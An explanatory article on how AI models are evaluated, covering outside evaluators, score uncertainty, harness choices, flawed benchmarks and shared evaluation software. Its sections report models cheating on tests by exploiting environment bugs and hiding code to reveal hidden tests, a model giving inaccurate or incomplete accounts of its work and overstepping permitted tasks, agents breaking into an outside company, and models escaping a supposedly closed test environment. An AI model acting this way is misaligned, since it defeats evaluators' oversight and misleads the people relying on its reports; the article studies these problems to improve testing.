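# Outside participation in AI evaluation: shared tests, independent evaluators and the limits of developers testing their own models

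## What an AI evaluation is and who takes part in it

An AI evaluation, or eval, tests what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. The companies that train these models (developers, or labs) evaluate their own models and report results in a system card, a document published with a new model. Since 2023, developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have also let outsiders take part, including academics, nonprofits, security firms, government institutes, and sometimes anyone with an account. What outsiders are allowed to do varies widely. Some write questions but never learn how an unreleased model answered them, while others work in the developer's offices with access to its records but may publish only part of what they find.

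### From a task to a score

The smallest unit of an evaluation is the task, a single test with defined inputs and a rule for success. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, describes one in which the model has to fix a program that lets people log in with an empty password.

A language model only produces text, so it needs other software, called a harness, to open files or run programs. The harness passes instructions to the model, carries out the commands the model writes, and returns the results, repeating this until the model stops. (Engineers also use "harness" for the software that runs many tasks at once and records them.) A test measures the model and the harness together. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) explains that a model may finish a long task in a harness that saves its progress and retries failed steps,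 but never finish it in a simpler one.

Then a grader decides whether the attempt succeeded. For the password task, the main grader is two small programs that try to log in with no password, and the model passes if the repaired software rejects both. Other tasks need a second language model that marks the answer against a written rubric, or a human expert, who is slower and more expensive. A good grader for a flight-booking task checks the airline's database, because a transcript can end with "Your flight has been booked" when no reservation exists.

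A pass usually counts as 1 and a fail as 0, and the score is the average over all tasks. Evaluators must also choose how to score repeated attempts, because the same model can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Suppose a model succeeds on 75% of attempts and gets three tries at each task. Anthropic calculates that it scores about 42% if it must succeed on all three tries. By the same arithmetic, it scores about 98% if one success is enough.

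A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring rule, that people use to compare models. MATH tests models on 5,000 mathematical problems, and HumanEval tests them on 164 Python programming problems.

### The standard error of a score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of questions that its authors might have written. A different draw would have given a somewhat different score. For tasks that a model either passes or fails, the standard error measures the typical size of that difference:

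$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Here $p$ is the share of tasks passed and $n$ the number of tasks. For a model that passes 70% of 500 tasks,

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{500}} \approx 0.0205,$$

or about 2 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so it runs from roughly 66% to 74%. Halving the error takes four times as many tasks.

A comparison between two models is less certain than a single score, because both scores carry an error. If two models each score near 70% on 500 tasks, the standard error of the gap between them is about 2.9 points, so the gap must exceed about 5.7 points to be statistically significant at the 95% level. Miller recommends comparing the models question by question on the same tasks. Models tend to find the same questions hard, and this shared difficulty cancels out when one model's score on each question is subtracted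 from the other's. If the correlation between the two models' scores on each question is 0.5, the gap only has to exceed about 4 points.

The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, which they often are not. MGSM, a benchmark of school mathematics, repeats each problem in many languages, and a model that misses a problem in French will probably miss it in German. When Miller corrected for this with results from Anthropic's models, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing model scores, a 2-point gap between models is often noise even on a few thousand questions, and most of the literature still reports scores without any measure of uncertainty.

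All of this concerns luck in the draw of questions, not contamination or broken tasks. Contamination is the presence of test material in a model's training data, which lets the model score well from memory. A contaminated benchmark with 50,000 questions would give a very precise but wrong score. As an example of a broken task, auditors of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical computer work, found that a task could ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the grader looked in one place.

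### Capability tests, safety tests and red teaming

A capability test measures what a model can do, such as writing working code or planning a laboratory procedure. A safety test checks for harmful behaviour, such as deceiving a user, or checks whether safeguards stop misuse. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* adds a third type, evaluations of the company's safety procedures. The types overlap, since developers run capability tests in biology and hacking largely to decide how strong the safeguards must be. A low score on those tests is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get a high one.

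In red teaming, people or other models try to make a system fail or misbehave so that the developer can fix the faults. Unlike a benchmark, which is a set test, red teaming lets testers adapt as they go. They typically produce a collection of successful attacks, and there may be no sensible percentage to report. If they find nothing, that is only weak evidence that a more patient attacker would also fail.

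In every case it matters which version of the model the testers had. Outsiders who test before release often get an early checkpoint, which is a copy of the model saved at one point in its training. The developer may keep changing the model after the testing ends.

### Five powers an outsider may hold

Readers can learn little about who controlled a test from the label "external", because developers can and do grant different powers over testing separately. There are at least five of these powers: writing the tests, running them, seeing inside the system, publishing the results, and affecting the decision to release.

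Writing the test is the easiest part of an evaluation to separate from the rest. For example, a volunteer who adds a test to OpenAI Evals, an open collection that OpenAI started in 2023, chooses the questions, but OpenAI decides whether to run them on an unreleased model and whether to disclose the score.

An outsider can also run a test using questions that someone else supplied. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with a set of malicious requests supplied by OpenAI. AISI devised a single attack that got the model to give forbidden hacking help across the whole set.

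Outside experts reviewed OpenAI's experiments on gpt-oss, but did not repeat them. OpenAI released this model in 2025 for anyone to download and modify. To estimate what a malicious user might achieve, its staff had retrained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the experts then spent several weeks examining the records and methods of that work. They recommended changes, and OpenAI adopted some and gave reasons for declining others.

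Outsiders can publish assessments of AI companies without access to their models. For MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024), reporters asked seven companies how they had kept a set of safety promises, and the article included two outside researchers' verdicts based on the written replies.

Of the powers outsiders can have, firm influence over a release is the rarest. The contract excerpts that OpenAI has published include no veto for the tester. Outsiders can have a weaker influence, as they did before the release of GPT-5. OpenAI asked a panel of specialists to try biological scenarios on a version of the model that refuses nothing, and to score how much it would help a novice. OpenAI used the scores when assessing whether to deploy the model, and wrote the account of the specialists' work in its system card.

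### Four kinds of evaluation

The usual forms of evaluation are different bundles of these powers.

| Form | Who writes the tests | Who runs them | What the evaluator sees | Who controls publication | Effect on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-run | Developer, often with public benchmarks | Developer | Everything | Developer | Developer decides |
| Invited | Usually the evaluator | Evaluator | What the agreement allows, often an unreleased model | Evaluator writes, developer reviews | Evidence for the developer |
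| Embedded | Developer and evaluator | Evaluator, within the developer's systems | Selected internal records and staff as well | Evaluator writes, developer may redact | Evidence for the developer |
| Fully external | Evaluator | Evaluator | The public product | Evaluator | None before release |

Developers usually evaluate their own models. The standard complaint is that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", as Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, told a workshop described in Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024). Speakers at the workshop wanted legal protection for fully external evaluators, who test a released product without the developer's agreement. These evaluators can publish without anyone's approval, but they start after the release decision and can examine only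 the product itself.

Invited evaluators start earlier. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside organisations early checkpoints, in some cases with the safeguards off, and let several of them read the model's reasoning traces, the intermediate text it produces before its answer. They still could not examine the company around the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most serious risks arise while a developer is using a model internally, long before release, and that testing the finished model is too late to address them. Apollo, which tests models for deception, has an interest in this argument because it wants to do embedded work itself, but the point about timing still holds.

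Real arrangements do not always have every feature of the category. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, agreed in November 2026 to place staff inside OpenAI for six weeks. They can inspect internal evaluations and at least one model that only OpenAI's employees use, but they cannot publish results about internal-only models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* warns that this access is not "employee-like".

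### Why developers invite outsiders, and why they limit them

The most obvious reason for developers to use outside evaluators is expertise, since few software companies employ enough virologists to judge whether a model's laboratory advice would work. Outsiders also catch what insiders overlook, because people who built a test tend to share its assumptions. OpenAI lists protection against "self-confirmation" among its reasons for outside assessment. Its other stated aim is trust, but a company can gain some trust just by announcing that outsiders are testing its models, whatever the terms.

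Developers have reasons for these limits, and some are good. Unreleased models and training methods are trade secrets. OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo's embedded staff on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, a magazine whose parent company has sued OpenAI. Security is a practical worry as well as a pretext. Irregular, which tests models' hacking skills for OpenAI, ran exercises in what it believed was a closed environment, but a configuration error let the models reach the public internet, as OpenAI disclosed. Developers have also failed to contain their own tests, so the incident supports stricter controls on everyone who tests such models.

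Shortages of money, equipment, skills and time limit participation even when those involved are willing. OpenAI asked the gpt-oss experts to review its experiments partly because few organisations outside the large labs have the computers and skills to repeat them. Someone also has to pay for the evaluators' time, and a developer that waits for their results may have to postpone a launch.

Companies do not advertise that reputation is one of their motives for controlling what outside evaluators publish. OpenAI says that it reviews outside publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the contract clause it published in 2025 requires written approval and names no grounds for refusal. Apollo's later terms are better on this point. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that they let OpenAI redact confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable.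 Some conditions protect both safety and reputation. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay keeps a working attack out of circulation, and it also means that the public learns of the problem and the fix together.

### From GPT-4 to the pledges of 2026

OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of unreleased models since GPT-4, which it launched in March 2023. That July, seven companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House, including better testing. The leading labs also pledged that year to open their models to the UK's new AI Safety Institute (the present AISI). Anthropic and Google DeepMind had done so by mid-2024, but Haven (2024), in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit*, could not establish whether OpenAI had given the institute any access before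 release. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to share models with the institute's American counterpart before and after release. A year later, the two companies ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the findings, as PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. After an accident in July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Anthropic promised in September to give embedded evaluators access like that of its employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. At the end of that month, six companies signed a White House accord that included work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

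## How a developer's choices change its own test results

A developer that tests its own model can change the score by a few points, and sometimes by dozens, without falsifying anything. It decides which version of the model to report, which harness to use, how to grade doubtful attempts, which benchmarks to trust and which subjects to test. Outside evaluators have to make most of these choices too, and their choices can affect the results just as much.

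### Reporting the best of several versions

Before a release, a developer may have several candidate versions of a model that differ in small details of their training. Suppose there are ten, all equally good, and each would pass 70% of an endless supply of similar tasks. The developer tests all ten on 500 tasks and publishes the highest score. Each score will typically be about 2.05 points above or below 70%, by the standard error formula given earlier. The published score will almost always be above 70%, because it is the highest of the ten.

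With 500 tasks the errors are close to a normal distribution, so the score of version $i$ is roughly $p + SE \cdot Z_i$, where $Z_i$ is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The expected gain from publishing the best of $N$ versions is then $SE \cdot e_N$, where $e_N$ is the average value of the largest of $N$ draws. If $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that one draw falls below $z$, then all $N$ fall below it with probability $\Phi(z)^N$. Differentiating this gives the density of the largest draw, and averaging over that density gives

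$$e_N = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z \, N \, \varphi(z) \, \Phi(z)^{N-1} \, dz,$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density. For ten versions the integral comes to about 1.54, so the expected gain is

$$1.54 \times 2.05 \approx 3.2 \text{ points}.$$

On average, the developer publishes 73.2% for a model that really passes 70% of such tasks.

| Versions tested | Gain in standard errors | Gain in points, independent errors | Gain in points, errors correlated at 0.5 |
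|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.1 | 3.6 |

The last column corrects the simple calculation, which slightly overstates the developer's gain because it treats the ten errors as independent. All ten versions face the same 500 tasks and tend to fail the same ones. The developer gains only from errors the versions don't share, so the gain is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between their results. Nearly identical versions will have a correlation above 0.5 and a smaller gain.

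Error bars do not solve this, because they are usually calculated as if the developer had tested one model once. A single score will be more than 1.96 standard errors above the true value about 2.5% of the time. With ten independent tries, the chance that at least one score is that far above it is about 22%.

A few points can matter when progress is slow. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that the best score on that benchmark, which has 500 programming tasks, rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. At scores near 80%, a developer that tested ten equally capable versions of a model and reported only the best result would gain up to 2.8 points, almost half of that increase.

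Testing ten versions and releasing the best is a sensible way to choose a product if the versions really differ. But using the same score to pick the winner and then advertise it biases the advertised score upward. A developer can remove the bias by testing the winner again on fresh tasks, where its expected score in this example goes back to 70%. Readers cannot correct for the bias themselves unless they know how many versions the developer tried. This applies to companies that tested private variants on Chatbot Arena, a public-vote ranking, before choosing one to list.

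### One model, two harnesses

The choice of harness can have a much bigger effect. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small two-dimensional puzzle games with no instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games, and the score depends on how few actions a model needs compared with a human. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% on the same games with the Provider Adapter harness.

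The two harnesses differ in what the model can remember. In the Standard harness, the model writes notes as it plays and carries forward the ones it chooses. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one step to the next. When the record of the game grows too long, the adapter uses compaction, which replaces older material with a summary.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains how the lack of these features affected an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness threw away the model's reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves.

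ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
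| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The headline scores are the best from each harness, so they come from two different effort levels. This makes little difference, since the gap at maximum effort is still 36 points. In the bottom row, Astra in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. Memory between steps mattered far more than effort at each step. Where both harnesses solved a game at the same effort level, the adapter runs also saved money by using 49% fewer tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes).

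ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the fair way to compare models from different companies, because every model gets the same minimal interface. The adapter score is a better estimate of what a customer gets, since OpenAI turns on the same features in its own products. Both are legitimate measurements, but comparing one model's adapter score with another's Standard score is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the most widely spread comparison did this, setting Astra's 99.9% with the adapter against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness. TNW had made the same mistake in its own launch coverage. On the Standard harness alone, there is still an impressive jump from 7.8% to 62.7%.

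OpenAI's launch announcement quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize as saying that Astra beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels. The quotation does not mention that this result also came from the adapter.

This episode is a good argument for self-run evaluation. OpenAI knew that it trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning, so it could recognise why Sol was playing badly. When its staff turned on retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output. ARC Prize now publishes results from both kinds of harness. OpenAI obviously wanted a higher score, but it was also right that the old score was weak evidence about the product people use. Developers can also afford to run such comparisons. The twelve runs in the table cost about $359,000 in total for one model on one benchmark.

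A weak harness is a more serious problem in safety work, where evaluators need to know the most a model can do. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) notes that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of the tasks in one version of the benchmark with an early harness and 28.3% with a better one. A company advertising its model has a strong reason to look for the better harness. It has less reason to keep looking if a high score would oblige it to add costly safeguards, so an outsider who is good at building harnesses is more useful in that case.

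### Grading attempts that break the rules

Independent evaluators face these choices too. METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems work on their own, tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Its main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. To estimate it, METR gives the model over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

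Sol often cheated, by which METR means that it exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task did not allow. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model that it had tested with the same harness, and calculated the time horizon in three ways:

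- If cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual rule, the horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours.
- If METR discards the attempts that involved cheating, it is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.
- If cheating counts as success, it is more than 270 hours.

The first figure puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below its Claude Mythos, according to Transformer. The last figure equals nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

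Counting cheating as failure makes sense for an employer who wants to know whether the model will do the job as instructed. But it may underestimate Sol's ability, because Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had not found a shortcut. Counting cheating as success gives Sol credit for work it did not do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. METR believes the wording of the instructions can also change how often a model cheats, so the choice of prompt affects the result too.

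METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, partly because of other benchmark scores that OpenAI had produced itself and shared with METR. OpenAI also had the right to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says that it changed none of its conclusions as a result. METR's account is useful because it includes all three numbers and the rule behind each. A developer could do the same in a system card.

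### Tests that reject correct answers

A score also depends on whether the tasks are sound, and developers have done some of the best work on this question. SWE-bench, a programming benchmark from 2023, takes its tasks from bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code, and has to repair the bug. Hidden tests then check that the bug is gone and that everything else still works. The programmers who made the original repair wrote these tests to check their own solution, so a different solution can be correct and still fail. In one task, the bug report described a program that ignored a setting called "copy". The hidden test required the repaired program to print a specific warning, but the programmers had agreed on its wording in a discussion that the model was not given.

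In 2024 OpenAI worked with the researchers who created SWE-bench and 93 software developers to remove flawed tasks from the benchmark. Three people reviewed each of 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, and a serious objection from any one of them was enough to reject it. They found vague descriptions in 38.3% of the tasks and potentially unfair tests in 61.1%. The review removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI chose 500 of the rest to form SWE-bench Verified. The best score of OpenAI's model GPT-4o rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. The new set was somewhat easier, but OpenAI found that scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the review had removed impossible tasks. OpenAI also published the reviewers' labels so that others could check them.

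The cleaned set still had many faults. Epoch AI, a research institute that also runs the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, was confident that only 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were flawed. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious problems in 59.4% of them:

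- 35.5% had tests that demanded one particular implementation. One test looked for a function named `get_annotation`, a name that the task description never mentioned.
- 18.8% had tests for features that the description did not ask for.
- 5.1% had other problems.

OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that looked most suspicious and found 59.4% of them broken, so that rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. The broken tasks number about 82, or 16% of all 500. This is a minimum, because the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks, and it is already well above Epoch AI's estimate.

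OpenAI's selection method also made it likely to find only one kind of error. An audit of tasks that a model fails will uncover tests that are too strict, but it will mostly miss tests that are too lenient, because models pass those. Correcting only the overly strict tests can raise scores. This can happen without the developer intending it, because people trying to improve a model naturally pay more attention to its failures.

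OpenAI also looked for inflated scores. It had GPT-5 question three models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) for up to 15 turns about each task to see what they had memorised. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID.

Overly strict tests and contamination make each other worse. A test that requires a function name the task never mentions is nearly impossible for a model that hasn't seen the task before, but easy for one that has memorised the original repair. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning included a detail from the project's later release notes. As it becomes harder for models to solve more tasks without having seen the answers, contamination can therefore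 account for more of the remaining progress. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

About five months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro as possibly broken. AI agents investigated each flagged task under a researcher's supervision, and 200 were judged broken, or 27.4% of all the public tasks. In a separate review, five engineers looked at each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken.

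This audit did look for lenient tests. The engineers named them as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, more than twice the agents' figure of 4.1%. The best models had reached 80.3% on the public tasks, or about 587 of 731. If 200 tasks were broken, only 531 were sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 56 broken ones, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. Lenient tests, memorised repairs or copying could each help explain this. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' edit histories.

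Outsiders other than Artificial Analysis also saw problems with SWE-Bench Pro before OpenAI did. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, appeared the day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark. The discussion there includes one person's audit of the entire set, which found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. This person had reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainers and received no reply. OpenAI's later audit was far more thorough, with at least 1,400 reviews by experienced engineers. It also had more effect, because OpenAI's recommendation had helped make the benchmark important.

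### Subjects that developers leave out

The choices described so far affect a test's score. A developer can also decide not to run a test, or not to report it. The best evidence on this concerns social impacts. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) searched 186 reports that developers had published with new models, and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders, for seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance for different groups of people, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content.

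Each report received a score from 0 to 3 on each subject. A report got 0 if it did not mention the subject, 1 for a vague remark, 2 for a concrete result, and 3 if it gave enough detail for a reader to understand how the developer got the result. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64.

The size of that gap is misleading, because some of it would appear even if developers and outsiders wrote equally good evaluations. The researchers found outside evaluations by searching for work on each subject, so a paper on bias was included because it covered bias. A developer's report was included because a model had been released, and it scored 0 on every subject it left out. The scale also measures how much detail a report gives, and a detailed evaluation can still use a poor method. The figures do show that people who rely on release reports alone will learn little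 about most of these subjects.

Comparing developers' reports with earlier ones is fairer. The average for models released in the first quarter of 2023 was 0.82. By the second quarter of 2025 it had fallen to 0.28, before recovering to 0.66 in the next quarter. These averages fluctuate, partly because different companies release models in different quarters, and the last one covers only 11 models. Reporting on bias fell from 1.5 to 0.32 and then rose to 1.09 over the same quarters. Environmental reporting did not recover, averaging 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 and 0.18 three years later.

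Some companies reported less than they used to, so a change in which companies were releasing models cannot explain all of the decline in reporting. Meta gave detailed results on bias for its early language models, up to Llama 2, but only vague remarks for its most recent release. Reuel and colleagues found similar declines at Google and Anthropic.

The researchers also interviewed ten people from organisations that build models. One said that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that, to avoid looking bad, companies reported nothing. Another said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Interviewees gave better reasons for some gaps, saying that nobody has good methods for measuring several of these impacts and that non-profit developers lack the staff. But Meta once published detailed environmental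 figures, so environmental impacts, at least, are not too hard to report.

Outsiders have filled many of the gaps in evidence on bias, sensitive content and unequal performance, which they can test by using the model. Without the developer's internal records, they cannot find out how much electricity it used in training or what it paid the people who labelled its data. Only 8% of developers' reports said anything about labelling and moderation work, and outsiders had published almost nothing on it either.

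### Acting on a bad result

The strongest evidence that a company's tests of its own models are more than advertising is that they sometimes cost it money. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October 2026, but cancelled the release at the end of September after internal tests. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. It sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done and tended to go beyond the task it was permitted to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on reporting its work to the user. OpenAI announced the cancellation a day before its annual developer conference.

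OpenAI could make this decision quickly because it had the model, the tests and, unlike an outside evaluator, the authority to stop the release.

Outsiders have much less information for judging whether the decision was consistent with later ones. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, but the newspaper's report did not identify them, as Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes. On 17 November OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes as the company's most capable model for complex professional work. According to the system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests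 of alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work.

That sounds like a form of the reporting problem that helped stop GPT-6.1. It may be much milder in the new model, and OpenAI may have had good reasons to accept it. An outsider would need both models' scores on the same tests, and the score OpenAI required for release, to know whether the model had improved enough or OpenAI had lowered its standard.

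## Shared evaluation software and open collections of tests

To tell whether one model behaves better than another, an outsider has to run the same tests on both in the same way. Developers, nonprofits and governments publish free software for this, often with a collection of tests that anyone can use and extend. OpenAI published its collection, OpenAI Evals, in March 2023. Volunteers could keep adding tests to it, unlike BIG-bench, a benchmark with a fixed list of tasks that hundreds of researchers wrote together.

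### A small test in OpenAI Evals

A simple test needs two text files and no programming. The first file holds the questions, one to a line, each with an ideal answer. In a worked example from OpenAI, the model has to write a database query in the language SQL. Shortened, one line looks like this:

```
{"input": "[list of tables] Q: how many car makers are there in Germany?",
 "ideal": "SELECT count(*) FROM car_makers JOIN countries ... = 'germany'"}
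```

The second file is the registry entry. It names the test, points to the questions and sets the method of grading. With the technical field names put into plain English, the entry for this test looks like this:

```
test:      spider-sql
questions: sql/spider_sql.jsonl
grading:   by a language model, with instructions for SQL
```

OpenAI supplies templates for two kinds of grading, text matching and model grading. If the question is what year Obama first won the presidency, matching software can check whether the answer contains "2008". This takes little compute and gives the same answer the same grade every time, but "He lost in 2008" would pass. Matching works badly for SQL because many different queries return the same result. The entry above therefore uses a model-graded template, in which a language model compares each answer with the ideal one and judges whether it is correct.

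The command `oaieval gpt-3.5-turbo spider-sql --max_samples 25` then runs 25 of the questions on GPT-3.5 Turbo. In OpenAI's example, the model got 20 right, a score of 80%. By the formula given earlier, the standard error is 8 points, so the 95% interval is about 64% to 96%. Grading is another source of error. The eval doesn't execute the SQL, and according to its registry entry, the grader may reject correct queries or accept wrong ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo is the only model listed in the log, so it apparently graded its own answers, although OpenAI recommends using a different model as the grader.

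OpenAI also suggests having GPT-4 write new questions. The five it wrote for the example all ask for the average horsepower of some group of cars, and two are identical. The ideal answer to the repeated question is wrong because it matches car ID numbers with manufacturer ID numbers, so a model that wrote a correct query could fail. This was only a demonstration, but it is a good argument for having someone check a test before it enters a shared collection.

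### From volunteers' tests to a hosted product

Volunteers submitted tests to OpenAI's *Evals* project through pull requests, which are proposals to add files to a project on the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI wrote in the project's introduction that its staff review these tests "when considering improvements to upcoming models". Staff merged accepted tests into the project's registry, where anyone could download them. People who ran the tests on OpenAI's models paid OpenAI for the requests.

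For a limited time, OpenAI gave GPT-4 access to people whose tests it accepted. Contributors had to release their questions and grading rules under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change or sell them. OpenAI also reserved the right to use the data to improve its products. That wording is broad enough to cover training, which would contaminate the tests. Other developers could also collect the questions by accident, since they were on a public website.

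At some point OpenAI stopped accepting tests with custom code. Contributors could still write their own instructions for a grading model, but they couldn't add a test that needed its own software, such as a simulated office where an agent has to complete a task. OpenAI gave no reason in its notice, but reviewing a stranger's program takes much longer than reading a list of questions, and running it is a security risk.

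OpenAI also built a hosted version of Evals, with a dashboard and an API (an interface for other programs), and recommended it over the open software. In June 2026 it announced that it would shut the hosted version down. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, existing tests become read-only on 31 October and the shutdown is scheduled for 30 November. OpenAI (2026) advises customers to move to Promptfoo, an open-source program they can run on their own machines.

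The shutdown notice covers the dashboard and the API but does not mention the original collection on GitHub, which seems to be open but rarely updated. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, showed in May 2025 that nobody had added code since December 2024, while Enterprise DNA, a software directory, lists an update in April 2026. Anyone with a copy of the open collection can keep using and changing it, whatever OpenAI decides, but customers of the hosted product have to rebuild their tests elsewhere.

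### Collections run by a nonprofit and a government

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, maintains lm-evaluation-harness, which runs standard benchmarks on models from many developers. Volunteers propose new tests through pull requests. EleutherAI decides which to merge, so a company cannot remove a test on which its model does badly.

AISI, the British government institute, released its own testing software, Inspect, in May 2024. Inspect runs many of the institute's tests of leading models, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. METR, Apollo Research, Anthropic and the US government's AI testing centre have also adopted it, according to *Joseph J. Allaire*, an encyclopedia article about its lead developer. Because these organisations share the software, it is less likely to be the cause if two of them get different results for the same model.

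Inspect has a companion collection of ready-made tests called Inspect Evals. In *Announcing Inspect Evals*, Allaire named Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute as partners in the project. By September 2025 the collection held more than 90 tests. Arcadia Impact, which maintains it, was asking donors for $50,000 to keep it going and argued that researchers would otherwise have to rely on "unmaintained research code from individual repos".

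On 8 May 2026 the maintainers stopped accepting code for new tests. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* describes the new system, in which authors keep the code in their own repository and submit a short file that points to it. The maintainers still accept fixes to the tests they already hold, according to Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide*. The new system saves them a lot of work, but users of new tests must again rely on individual repositories, whose authors may lose interest. Arcadia Impact had told donors that the collection would solve this problem.

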